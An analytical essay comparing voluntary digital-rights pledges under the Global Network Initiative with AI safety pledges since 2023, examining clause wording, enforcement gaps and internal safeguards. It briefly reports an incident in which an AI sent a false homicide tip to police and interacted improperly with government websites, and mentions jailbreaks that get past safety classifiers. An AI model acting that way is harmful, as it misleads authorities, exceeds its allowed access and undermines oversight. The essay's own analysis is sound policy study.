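# What voluntary digital-rights frameworks predict for voluntary AI safety pledges

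## Voluntary pledges on digital rights and on AI safety

A voluntary pledge is a public promise that no law requires a company to make or keep. Internet companies have made such pledges about their users' privacy and free expression since 2008, mainly through the Global Network Initiative (GNI). Since 2023, frontier developers, the companies that build AI models at or near the limit of current capability, have made similar pledges about safety. They promise to test their models for dangerous abilities, report publicly on what the models can do and, in the extreme case, hold back a model whose risks they cannot control.

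Voluntary digital-rights pledges have an eighteen-year record, compared with three years for AI safety pledges, so they are an obvious place to look for evidence about how the AI pledges will hold up. How useful that evidence is depends on how similar the two cases are, and comparing them requires some history.

### From the Shi Tao case to the Global Network Initiative

On the night of 20 April 2004, Shi Tao, an editor at a business newspaper in Hunan, China, sent an e-mail abroad. It contained the text of an internal message to Chinese journalists about the dangers surrounding the fifteenth anniversary of the Tiananmen Square massacre, according to The Irish Times' *Yahoo accused over jailing of journalist*. A year later, a court sentenced Shi to ten years in prison for disclosing state secrets.

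The judges relied partly on customer information from Yahoo's Hong Kong subsidiary, which matched an internet address in use at 11:32 that evening to the telephone number and street address of Shi's newspaper. The Congressional-Executive Commission on China, a US government body, reprinted this passage of the verdict in *Yahoo! Cited in Court Decision as Providing Evidence* (2005).

Reporters Without Borders, a press-freedom group, publicised the passage in September 2005 and called Yahoo "a Chinese police informant". Yahoo's co-founder Jerry Yang replied at a forum in Hangzhou that the company had to comply with local law wherever it did business. "We don't know what they want that information for," he added. Journalists' groups and scholars objected that nobody outside the company knew what sort of legal order Yahoo had received, or how it decided whether such an order was lawful.

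On 15 February 2006, two subcommittees of the US House of Representatives heard testimony on the matter from Yahoo, Microsoft, Google and Cisco. The opening statements printed in the House Committee on International Relations' *The Internet in China* (2006) cover another Yahoo user, Li Zhi, who was serving eight years in prison; Microsoft's closure of a Chinese blog, for readers everywhere, at Beijing's informal request; Google's censored Chinese search engine; and Cisco's sales of filtering equipment. Christopher Smith, the Republican chair, spoke of a "sickening collaboration", and the Democrat Tom Lantos told the companies, "Your abhorrent activities in China are a disgrace."

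Smith also said he would welcome a code of conduct written by the companies themselves, citing as precedents the Sullivan principles for firms operating in apartheid South Africa and the MacBride principles for Northern Ireland. He then threatened legislation, announcing that he would introduce a bill, the Global Online Freedom Act, within a couple of days. Yahoo meanwhile faced a US lawsuit over the Shi Tao case, which the parties settled out of court in November 2007, according to Chinese Human Rights Defenders' *Shi Tao (师涛)*.

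The Global Network Initiative (GNI) launched in October 2008. According to a GNI fact sheet, the launch followed two years of negotiation, so the talks must have started around the time of the 2006 hearing. Google, Microsoft and Yahoo were the founding companies, and several of their critics joined with them. Human Rights Watch, the investment firm Boston Common Asset Management and the head of Harvard's Berkman Center for Internet & Society had all submitted statements to the hearing, and all three institutions later took part in GNI. Company and non-company representatives hold equal numbers of seats on its board.

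It is hard to tell how much of this Congress brought about. Lantos was sure that the companies would have carried on as before without attention from Congress. But he was not neutral, and another member, Eni Faleomavaega, mentioned the same morning that American internet companies were reportedly already considering a common response. The Shi Tao verdict had become public before both remarks. Perhaps that exposure started the talks and the prospect of a statute kept the companies in them.

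Three years after GNI's launch, the UN Human Rights Council endorsed the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. Under this standard, states must protect human rights, companies must respect them, and victims must have access to a remedy. Companies' responsibility includes human rights due diligence, a continuing process of finding, reducing and reporting the harm they may do to people's rights. The Guiding Principles are not a treaty and create no new legal obligations for companies, but they weaken Yang's defence because a company's responsibility to respect rights holds whether or not the local government meets its own duty. GNI now cites them as a source for its own rules.

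Facebook, now Meta, joined GNI in 2013, and seven telecoms operators and equipment vendors followed in 2017. *GNI Releases 2025 Annual Report* (Anjum, 2026) put the membership at 125, including 19 that joined during 2025. That figure overstates GNI's size as a check on industry because it includes campaign groups, academics and investors. GNI assessed eleven companies in its fourth round of assessments, which covered 2021 and 2022.

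### The AI pledges since 2023

The White House announced the first major set of AI pledges on 21 July 2023. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to measures including outside testing of new models, protection against theft and public reporting. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* lists eight obligations and identifies no mechanism for enforcing any of them.

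Sixteen companies signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, including all seven from the White House list and firms from South Korea, China, France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, according to the text archived in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). A safety framework is a developer's own policy stating which model capabilities count as dangerous and what the developer will do when a model reaches them. Each company could set its own danger thresholds, with input from governments and others "as appropriate".

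On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a further accord, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", at the White House. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). They promised internal controls, an independent external auditor to check whether the controls work, and a board committee at each company to read the auditors' reports. Trump called the arrangement "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

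Deadlines followed in December. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, the six companies are to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026, and the controls and board committees are due by the end of January. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, described these deadlines as binding and added that nobody knows what, if anything, will happen to a company that misses one.

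President Macron of France gathered a different group for the Paris Call of 9 November 2026, a declaration in which developers promise shutdown mechanisms, disclosure of known risks and support for outside evaluation where appropriate. Two published lists of signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies, and is marked as open to new endorsements. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next morning, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone to the governments and omits the Japanese developer Sakana AI from the companies. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury Secretary took part in the discussion.

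The most recent and loosest text is the Dumfries House Principles, published on 4 December 2026 by a group of AI leaders whom King Charles had first convened in Scotland. The principles cover human control, prudence and a fair sharing of benefits. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) states that the organisers do not aim to prescribe a system of regulation.

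Of these companies, only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both White House documents, the Seoul commitments and the Paris Call. Microsoft signed the Paris Call but not the September White House document, while Google and Meta signed the September document but not the Paris Call. Unlike laws, these pledges are optional, so when a government announces that "the industry" has agreed to something, some companies may not have signed.

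### What the two sets of pledges have in common

Some companies have made both kinds of pledge. Google and Microsoft appeared before the House in 2006, helped found GNI two years later, and signed both the White House commitments of 2023 and the Seoul commitments. Meta had been in GNI for ten years when it made its first AI pledge. All three therefore already had experience of making commitments to outsiders when they made their AI pledges. The overlap is only partial, since OpenAI and Anthropic did not exist when GNI began.

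The legal position is similar too. No statute requires a company to join GNI, and none required companies to sign the AI pledges of 2023, 2024 or 2026. However, Davis Wright Tremaine's lawyers pointed out that the US Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and that it has sometimes treated a broken public promise as one. This power covers what companies tell the public in general, so a company that breaks a voluntary pledge may run some legal risk, whether the pledge concerns privacy or AI.

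In both fields, companies also write much of the procedure they follow. GNI's member companies negotiated common principles and guidelines with its other members, and GNI asks each company to make good-faith efforts to implement them and to improve over time. AI developers have more discretion, since each writes its own safety framework and, under the September accord, brings in its own auditor.

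Outside pressure is therefore the main sanction. Yahoo's troubles came from a press-freedom group, a congressional hearing, a lawsuit and unhappy investors, and the AI pledges depend on much the same kinds of pressure. Tewari and Hickok (2026), both members of GNI's staff, write in *Global Cooperation and Leadership on AI Safety* that the international framework for AI safety relies largely on voluntary commitments, with no binding enforcement and no independent international institution able to judge whether anyone keeps them. In Stanciuc's report on the Paris Call, the French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacks teeth.

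The comparison is limited because GNI's members promise mainly to resist government demands for data or censorship, whereas AI developers promise mainly to restrain themselves. Evidence of how companies respond to police orders may therefore be of little use in predicting how they will respond to alarming results from their own tests.

Cybersecurity is another possible model. Tewari and Hickok report that participants at a meeting GNI co-hosted in February 2026 looked to that field, where decades of cooperation produced shared lists of vulnerabilities and a habit of exchanging information. Cybersecurity may well be the better guide to how technical standards develop, but GNI is the closer match for the narrower question of what large technology companies do with public promises that nobody can enforce.

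### From a pattern to a prediction

What GNI's members did is a reason to expect the same of AI developers only if whatever caused it is also present in AI. A prediction therefore has to start from a pattern in the digital-rights record, propose a cause for it, and look for that cause among AI companies. The pattern should recur where the cause is present, but the prediction should be weakened or dropped if the cause is weaker or missing.

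In digital rights, a code of conduct emerged after a legislator threatened legislation, plausibly because companies facing a law would rather write the rules themselves. If that is the reason, companies should make AI safety pledges when legislation looks close.

The two American pledges fit the explanation that companies sign when they face a threat of legislation. In July 2023 the White House presented the commitments together with plans for an executive order and bipartisan legislation, and they were to last only until regulations on substantially the same issues took effect. The accord of September 2026 came amid grassroots opposition to data centres from voters of both parties, and its signatories conceded that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time. The Seoul pledge fits less well, because no single legislature could threaten companies from California,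 Beijing, Abu Dhabi and Paris at once. An invitation from two host governments and the publicity of a summit seem to explain those signatures better.

The same history contains another cause that is much harder to find in AI, a documented injury to one person. Shi Tao was serving ten years in prison, and a court had recorded Yahoo's part in his conviction. Campaigners and investors could use that record to press Yahoo. It probably helped groups like theirs win half the seats on GNI's board, though there is no way to test this. None of the AI pledges described above grew out of a similar case, and no campaign group or investor signed the September accord. A forecast, based on GNI, that AI developers will soon give their critics half the seats on a governing board would therefore rely on a cause that has not so far appeared, though a well-documented scandal involving an identifiable victim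 could change that quickly.

These predictions deserve only modest confidence, even when the relevant cause is present. The digital-rights record comes largely from one organisation and a small number of companies, and the causes proposed for it are interpretations of history that no one has tested by experiment. It helps to state in advance what would count against a prediction. For example, a run of stricter AI pledges at a time when no legislature was considering a law would count against the claim that companies make pledges to get ahead of legislation.

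## What the pledges promise and who can rewrite them

A pledge can be tested only if it is clear in advance what would count as breaking it. A watchdog, meaning a campaign group, journalist or researcher who checks companies without being commissioned by them, may suspect that a developer has broken its pledge. It then needs to know what evidence would show a breach, when the deadline was, and who decides. GNI's members agreed on a vague standard but gave their board the job of applying it. AI developers have sometimes made more specific promises, but they have mostly reserved the right to judge their own compliance.

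### Good faith and local law

Companies in the Global Network Initiative (GNI) promise effort rather than results. According to GNI's *Assessment FAQ*, its board decides every two or three years whether each company is "making good-faith efforts to implement the GNI Principles with improvement over ...". A company can therefore pass even if it handed over data it should have protected, as long as its procedures are sound and improving. In principle, a company might also fail just because its procedures haven't improved.

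A second clause covers the conflict between national law and human rights that Yahoo faced in China. Members should comply with all applicable laws and respect internationally recognised human rights wherever they operate. Where national law falls short of international standards, they should avoid or reduce the harm and honour human rights principles "to the greatest extent possible". Since members should also obey the law, "possible" seems to mean possible within the law. Had the clause applied in 2004, Yahoo could arguably have handed over Shi Tao's details under a valid Chinese order and still complied with the clause's wording, as long as it had made a real attempt to limit the harm.

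GNI's board, where companies hold only half the seats, reaches a verdict on each company as a whole. GNI accepts that the board cannot judge how a company handled each government request, since some members have billions of users and receive thousands of requests a year. Instead, a GNI-accredited assessor examines the company's procedures and a set of real cases, GNI's accountability committee makes an initial finding, and the board decides. The board can prescribe corrective steps, put the company under special review or, if it still falls short, end its membership.

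### The promise to stop

The strongest commitment in the AI pledges dates from Seoul in May 2024. According to the text AGORA archived, the sixteen signatories "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" in extreme cases where they cannot bring its risks below their thresholds.

Each company both sets the threshold and estimates the risk that remains once its safeguards are in place. If the risk is above the threshold, the company may abandon the model, but it may also add safeguards, redo the estimate or raise the threshold, because the preamble allows approaches to "evolve" as long as the company gives its reasons in public. The pledge also bans developing a model whose risk is above the threshold, but developers usually find out what a model can do by training it. A company could therefore break that half of the promise only if it foresaw the danger, or discovered it partway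 through, and continued anyway.

The drafters seem to have noticed the difficulty. They added that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", but did not say who should assess this. Companies must also explain how, "if at all", governments, academics and the public take part in judging the risks, so a company that involves none of them can comply by saying so.

Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, made similar promises in December 2024. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) finds that the wording is close to that of the Seoul commitments, and in places identical, so Seoul probably inspired it directly. The companies promised to red-team their models (deliberately attack them to find dangerous behaviour), to be open about capabilities and limitations, and to set up internal structures responsible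 for security. They went further than the Seoul commitments on protecting data and critical infrastructure, and included a line on open-source models.

The main difference is that the Seoul text centres on red lines, levels of risk that a company must not cross, and the Chinese text does not. Singer suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive when Beijing was using AI to lift the economy and, after an earlier crackdown on technology companies, wanted to show that it was not overregulating.

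### The White House accord of September 2026

The September accord is a single page. It has fewer than 400 words and makes four substantive points, according to AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026). Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quoted those points at length.

Each company is to run "robust internal controls" that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The controls should also ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". An internal team checks that the controls work, fixes any that don't, and reports to the board committee, as does the external auditor.

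Görgen (2026) reported in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* that some 20 executives and investors came to the White House lunch on the day of the signing. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Alex Karp of Palantir attended but are not among the signatories.

The company chooses the auditor, and the auditor reports only to the company's board. Görgen, a critic of the accord, objects that no public authority receives the reports or can impose a penalty. House Speaker Mike Johnson talked of "consequences" for companies that break the accord but did not name any. Trump suggested that about ten people might "watch over the whole enterprise", according to Rugaber and colleagues.

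On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The chairman's appointment may matter because the commission is the agency that has sometimes treated a broken public promise as a deceptive practice. Duball noticed that on the day of the signing, Trump had left the commission out of his list of agencies that would deal with misuse of AI.

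The task force and the companies agreed on the accord's deadlines on 3 December, and some are firmer than others. By the end of the year, each company is to hire an auditor, form its internal team and announce a roadmap for its technical controls. The January deadline for those controls covers only "minimum internal standards". The deadline for the board committee is softer. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company "will aim to" have the committee meet by the end of January. Stan pointed out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

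The wording also changed between September and December. The auditor's job in September was to assess whether the controls were working, but in December it was "to monitor model safety", which could be a wider job or a looser description of the same one. The September version said models were not to enter technical systems in "unintended" ways, and the December version replaced "unintended" with "unexpected". These are different tests, because a company that has seen a model break into systems during trials might well expect an intrusion it never intended. Perhaps nobody meant to change the substance, but watchdogs and companies can now choose between two versions.

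### The Paris Call

The Paris Call of 9 November is longer and broader, and the strength of its wording varies considerably. In the text on Government.nl, developers "commit" to some things but only "acknowledge" the danger that people will strip the safeguards from models whose files anyone can download, and an acknowledgement creates no obligation they could breach. On serious incidents, the signatories recognise the value of better reporting and "of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

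In Paris, developers committed to building mechanisms that can shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. This is weaker than the Seoul pledge because developers didn't specify when they would use these mechanisms, while in Seoul companies named a situation in which they would stop.

One much tougher sentence commits the signatories to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that national authorities have established or recognised, under the oversight of those authorities. How much this demands depends on what each country's authorities have done. It adds the most where an authority has endorsed a standard without making it compulsory, because a company has nothing to comply with if no standards exist and already has to comply if they are law.

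The complaint from the French safety group CeSIA that the declaration lacks teeth is therefore fairly well founded. Companies accepted no deadlines or penalties, and Stanciuc adds that they did not agree on shared limits on risk.

Even the list of signatories is uncertain. Three states appear only on the Dutch government's list, which gives 9 November as the signing date for all nine. That date conflicts with the explanation that the three endorsed the call late. Late endorsements also would not explain why Sakana AI is missing from the Dutch list. Anyone who wants to hold Sakana AI to the Paris Call would first have to establish that it signed.

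### Five clauses and three questions

The table lists one clause from each of five texts, along with what would show a breach, by what date, and who decides. The date for the September accord comes from the December statement.

| Clause | What would show a breach | By what date | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNI: good-faith efforts, with improvement over time | Poor procedures, or no progress since the last assessment | Each assessment, every two to three years | GNI's board |
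| Seoul, 2024: no model whose risks stay above the threshold | A release despite the company's own finding that the risk was too high | None | The company |
| Chinese commitments, 2024: red-teaming for severe threats | A release with no red-teaming | None known | No known judge |
| White House accord, 2026: an external auditor | No auditor hired | 31 December 2026 | Nobody named |
| Paris Call, 2026: support for independent evaluation | A refusal where evaluation was "appropriate" and "proportionate" | None | Nobody named, so in practice the company |

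The auditor clause is the easiest to check, because each company either will or won't have an auditor on 1 January 2027. But the public may not find out whether it does, because the companies promised to announce a roadmap, not the name of an auditor. A company could also satisfy the clause by appointing an auditor who had not yet seen anything.

A breach of the Seoul clause would be hard to prove, though the clause looks just as definite. Suppose a company's threshold is a model that would give a novice serious help in making a biological weapon. Its staff find that a new model could do this, add a filter, judge the filter adequate and release the model. A month later an outside researcher gets past the filter. The company can reply that it promised to deploy a model only if it assessed the remaining risk as acceptable, and that it made such an assessment. The researcher has shown only that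 the assessment was wrong. Proving a breach would take something like an internal document, written before the release, in which staff put the risk above the threshold, and outsiders rarely see such documents.

As Singer describes the Chinese clause, even a brief round of red-teaming might be enough to comply. But China's industry ministry may informally judge compliance. The alliance of companies that led the effort takes guidance from the ministry, and the think tank that announced the commitments belongs to it. A Chinese company that ignored them would risk displeasing its regulator, a risk that a Canadian or French company would hardly face for ignoring the Seoul commitments.

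The Paris clause shows best how qualifiers weaken a promise. Without them, developers would promise to support the evaluation of their models by qualified independent evaluators. If a qualified university laboratory asked for access to a new model and the company refused, that would be at least good evidence of a breach. But the actual promise applies only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", so the company can answer that the model poses little risk, even though the laboratory wanted access in order to measure that risk. The promise must also be "consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company that has never given outsiders access can cite that practice as a reason to keep refusing. With these qualifiers, it is hard to describe a refusal that would clearly break the promise.

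The first half of the same sentence commits developers, without qualifiers, to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. A leaked memo showing that a company knew of a risk and kept it quiet would be strong evidence that it had broken this commitment. The result therefore depends on which clause is chosen. The Seoul commitments would also have done better with a different clause, since anyone could see whether a company had published its safety framework by the February 2025 summit.

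Most of the checkable clauses concern paperwork. Companies accepted deadlines for publishing a framework, hiring an auditor and announcing a roadmap. They accepted none for the clauses about dangerous models, and perhaps could not have, since nobody knows when such a model will appear. GNI has the same bias, because its assessors look mainly at systems and policies. Developers will therefore probably meet most of their dated promises, and arguments over breaches will probably concern the undated ones. If several companies still have no auditor in mid-January, that will be early evidence against this forecast.

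### Who may change the words

A company that is about to break a promise may be able to change it first. GNI makes this difficult for any one member because all members answer to the same principles. A company can correct factual errors in its assessment and suggest redactions, but the board applies the standard.

The Seoul text lets each company rewrite its own framework as long as it explains the changes publicly. Anthropic, for example, has since rewritten its policy. The requirement to give reasons has some value, because critics can quote the old version against the new one, but no signatory needs anyone's consent to change its framework. The text has no procedure for changing the commitments that all signatories share. The White House commitments of 2023 lapse once comparable regulation takes effect, so a legislature could end them without the companies rewriting anything.

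The September accord has changed through meetings and announcements. The December deadlines came from a meeting between the task force and the companies, and the White House published them on a social-media account. No campaign group, academic or investor appears in reports of that meeting.

The government has also added a demand to those in the accord. In October Anthropic disclosed that its AI had sent a false homicide tip to police in Philadelphia and had interacted improperly with government websites. The White House responded that AI companies must report security incidents and repair any harm. "This notification and remediation process is not optional," the task force warned. *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) called the statement a striking assertion of federal authority so soon after Trump had endorsed a voluntary system. The accord's four points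 include no duty to report incidents to the government, so a company that signed in September faced a new obligation within weeks. It is unclear what law, if any, authorizes it.

Görgen reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been meeting since July to set up a Standards Authority for Frontier AI. They plan to launch it by early 2027, and it would define, among other things, how companies report incidents. It could also judge whether companies keep their AI pledges, a role no one fills now. GNI's example suggests looking first at who gets seats on the authority's board, and so far its planners come from the companies.

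### The case for loose wording

There is a reasonable case for loose wording, and part of it appears in the Seoul text, where the companies reserved the right to change their approaches "given the evolving state of the science". This argument is persuasive for thresholds. Nobody in 2024 could have set a numerical limit that would still be right two years and several generations of models later, and a company stuck with an obsolete limit might ignore the whole pledge. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was still saying at the September signing that how to address the risks was "under discussion".

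The argument does not apply to the other two questions, however. Setting a deadline for hiring an auditor and naming someone to decide whether a company has kept its word require no advance in science. GNI's members named such a judge even though their standard was as soft as good faith. They also have a more lasting excuse for soft wording than AI developers do, because governments will keep making laws that conflict with human rights, while the science of AI risk should mature.

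The other defence is that strict texts attract fewer signatories. Singer argues that voluntary commitments cannot replace regulation but can set a minimum that most developers accept, and that this minimum is worth little if one of the two leading AI countries stays out. China's experience seems to support this defence. The organisers of the Seoul commitments approached Chinese companies beforehand, but only Zhipu signed the text, which was built around red lines. Seven months later, seventeen Chinese companies signed a text without red lines. But the sponsor may have mattered more than the wording, since the second text had a domestic sponsor with ministry backing. Singer also thinks the companies' absence from Seoul did not necessarily reflect a lack of interest.

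The pledges became only partly stricter between 2024 and 2026. If their wording were loose mainly because the science was young, they should have grown stricter as the science improved. The White House accord added external auditors, board committees and eventually dates, but neither its four points nor the Paris Call includes a promise to withhold a dangerous model. Dropping that promise, which was part of the Seoul commitments, did not bring in more companies. Sixteen signed in Seoul, compared with six in Washington and nine or ten in Paris. The Paris text credits the Seoul commitments with laying the groundwork, so companies that signed both may regard the older promise as still in force, although they did not repeat it.

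## What the pledges changed inside companies

Even a loosely worded promise can change a company's behaviour if someone inside has the job of keeping it. Suppose the police order a telecoms operator's local office to hand over the names of everyone whose phone was near a protest. Without a procedure, a junior lawyer may have to decide alone, within hours, whether to refuse. If the operator has promised to resist overbroad orders and has set up a procedure for doing so, the lawyer can pass the order to a specialist at headquarters and truthfully tell the police that company rules forbid an answer until the specialist replies.

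In this example, the pledge has created a post, a procedure and a way to pass hard decisions to someone more senior. This is probably the best argument that voluntary pledges work, because it does not depend on penalties. Staff who want to refuse or delay something need only a rule they can point to. The argument should apply equally to a researcher at an AI developer who thinks a launch should wait.

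### Human rights staff at GNI's members

There is good evidence that GNI's members created such posts and procedures. In its fourth round of assessments, GNI reviewed how companies had responded to the previous round's recommendations. Global Network Initiative's *The GNI Principles at Work* (2023) lists new or expanded senior positions responsible for human rights, more staff training, stronger escalation and new checks on whether employees follow company policy. The recommendations were not binding, and a company could reject one if it explained why to GNI's board at the next assessment.

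Assessors made 66 new recommendations in that round, 24 of them on governance, more than in any other category. Many repeated themes from earlier rounds. GNI takes this repetition as a sign that improvement is a continuing process, but it could also mean that companies were slow to fix the same weaknesses.

GNI assessed six more members in 2025. *Insights from the 2025 GNI Public Assessment Report* (Anjum, 2026) describes how the longer-standing members have built GNI's principles into their management. Google placed its Human Rights Executive Council inside its Trust & Compliance Council and enlarged its human rights team. At Meta, the president of global affairs and the chief legal officer jointly oversee this work, and staff can escalate a case as far as the chief executive. Meta's human rights team uses set thresholds to decide when a risk needs further assessment.

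Verizon's arrangement is the closest to the example of the junior lawyer. The company has a group of attorneys dedicated to business and human rights. Its guidelines for foreign law-enforcement requests require a specialist human rights review of high-risk demands, so an employee who receives one has a reason to wait for that review.

Three newer members, which GNI was assessing for the first time, had more to improve. GNI praised Zoom for handling government requests systematically but recommended a dedicated human rights function under senior direction. It liked the practical design of the Digital Human Rights Playbook at MTN, an African telecoms group, but wanted a simpler version, adapted to local conditions, for regional staff who are not experts. This gap seems important because regional staff often receive the government orders. GNI recommended that the Wikimedia Foundation, which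 runs Wikipedia and relies heavily on its volunteer communities, write down standard protocols for answering government demands.

An escalation route can also fail for reasons outside the company's control. Some local subsidiaries cannot legally tell their parent company about a government demand, so a specialist at headquarters may never hear of the case. In the fourth round, assessors recommended that company policies address this.

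### What happened to actual demands

A better test of these procedures is whether they lead companies to refuse or narrow more demands. The Global Network Initiative (GNI) collects relevant cases, normally at least eight per company assessment, and in February 2024 it published a sample from the fourth round. According to *GNI Releases Case Studies from the Fourth Assessment Cycle* (2024), the sample leaves out many of the most sensitive cases, and GNI edited the rest to remove sensitive details. In *Assessment Reports*, GNI says it aggregates cases, and anonymises some, so that companies can keep pushing back on overbroad demands.

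That reason is sensible, because a government that learns how a company resisted one order can draft the next one more carefully. But outsiders then cannot work out how often members refuse. GNI also says the cases are not a statistical sample of the thousands of demands its members receive, so even the complete set would not give a refusal rate.

*The GNI Principles at Work* contains one indirect sign that refusals mattered. Fifteen years earlier, most governments had little or no clear authority to demand user data or censorship from internet services. Many have since expanded their powers, which GNI attributes "in no small part" to its members' resistance. If GNI is right, companies refused often enough for governments to notice.

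One of the newer methods GNI describes is direct access, which lets a government take data from a network without asking or notifying the company. The company then receives no demand that a human rights lawyer could narrow. Resistance may therefore have been a mixed success, protecting some users for several years and then encouraging governments to go around the companies.

### From a test result to a safeguard

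An AI developer's safety framework does the job of these procedures by linking test results to required safeguards. Anthropic's launch of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 is a well-documented example. The company's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and the relevant one concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) defines this threshold as the ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain, produce or use such weapons.

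Until then Anthropic had released all its models under a baseline, AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2), which included training them to refuse dangerous requests. A model at the threshold needs the stricter ASL-3 safeguards. So does a model that Anthropic has not shown to be sufficiently far below the threshold, according to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*. Because of this second condition, staff who want lighter safeguards have to show that a model is clearly below the threshold, and colleagues who are worried about it do not have to prove that it is dangerous.

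The previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, passed that test, although it had improved at tasks that stand in for parts of making a biological weapon. Opus 4 did clearly better on such tasks, including some about acquiring viruses, and some outside testers told Anthropic that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested before. Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out the need for ASL-3. It released Opus 4 under the stricter safeguards and a less capable model, Claude Sonnet 4, under ASL-2, according to the system card it published with the two models.

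The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that read users' requests and Claude's answers in real time and block harmful information. At first they covered only biological weapons. Anthropic designed them to stop universal jailbreaks, ways of writing prompts that reliably get past a model's protections. It offered rewards to outsiders who found one.

The company also introduced more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. For instance, two people had to approve access to the weights. Limits on outgoing data would slow down a thief copying such a large file and make the thief easier to catch. The classifiers used extra computing power, which Anthropic called moderate, and sometimes blocked legitimate questions.

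The test results for Opus 4 supported a decision that Anthropic had largely made already. After releasing 3.7 Sonnet, the company decided to apply stricter safeguards to its next most advanced model, even if it had not established that the model needed them, because it wanted to be ready and to start improving the safeguards early. It also said that it might remove the safeguards if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

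The framework probably led to the preparation. Staff knew from it in advance which safeguards a more dangerous model would require, and they built them before they were sure they needed them. It is unknown how Anthropic would have acted if the results had been a surprise and the safeguards had not been ready. Following the policy would then have meant holding back its best model, and Anthropic has since removed its promise to pause in such a situation.

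### Two decisions to hold back

In April 2026 Anthropic did hold back a model, restricting Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations to use in securing their own software. Its reason was what it called a leap in the model's hacking ability. The research group Epoch AI (2026) reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but it was unclear how much the model helped in practice with finding them. Anthropic's stated reason therefore seems at least partly sound.

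The restriction must have cost Anthropic some sales, but not for long. On 9 June it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model, according to its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). A model that its maker considers too dangerous to sell also attracts a lot of publicity, which may have offset some of the lost sales. Anthropic separately disabled its Mythos and Fable models, but the Trump administration had ordered it to, according to Aldane's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models*, so the shutdown is not evidence of voluntary restraint.

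The Chinese developer Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro to limit misuse, The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%. Anyone can download the weights of Moonshot's models and run them without the developer's filters, so changing the training data was one of the few safeguards likely to stay with the model.

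The previous Kimi model had scored 33% on the same test. Moonshot gave up 9.5 points of a possible 57.5-point gain, or about a sixth, and released a model that scored 81%, still much better at hacking than its predecessor. This restraint was real but limited. A company concerned mainly about cyberattacks might have asked whether even that score was too high.

Neither decision clearly resulted from a pledge. Anthropic had signed several pledges and had its own framework, but it also had reason to fear being blamed if criminals used Mythos to attack a hospital or a bank. Moonshot had the same reason to worry about its reputation, and it also has to satisfy a government.

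### Did the pledges cause the changes?

Most of this evidence comes from interested parties. GNI's account of its members appears in its own publications, and companies help govern and fund it. Anthropic wrote the thresholds for Opus 4, interpreted the tests and judged its safeguards sufficient. There is still little reason to doubt that the posts and procedures exist, since it would be hard for Google to invent a council and deceive an assessor about it. Claims about their effects are more doubtful. Global Network Initiative's *GNI Releases Public Report on 2021/2022 Independent Company Assessments* (2023) states that users "are benefiting" from the principles, but GNI's assessments can't establish this because they do not judge how a company handled any individual case.

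Evidence from outside the companies is less encouraging. Ranking Digital Rights, a group that scores technology companies on their published policies, reports a record 313 internet shutdowns in 2025. Governments order these shutdowns, and telecoms operators almost always carry them out. Shutdowns rose even as operators added procedures, so new procedures are poor evidence that harm has fallen. The rise does not show that the procedures failed, because there might have been even more shutdowns without any resistance.

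Global Voices' *A decade of digital rights* (2025) criticises Meta and Google, two of the companies whose governance GNI described favourably. Meta ended its third-party fact-checking programme in the United States, and Google's YouTube removed "gender identity" from its hate speech policy. Global Voices sees a possible shift towards justifying what companies already do. These changes don't necessarily break a GNI promise, since GNI is concerned mainly with government demands. But they are a reminder that when an objection is escalated to the chief executive, the chief executive has to hear it but can still reject it.

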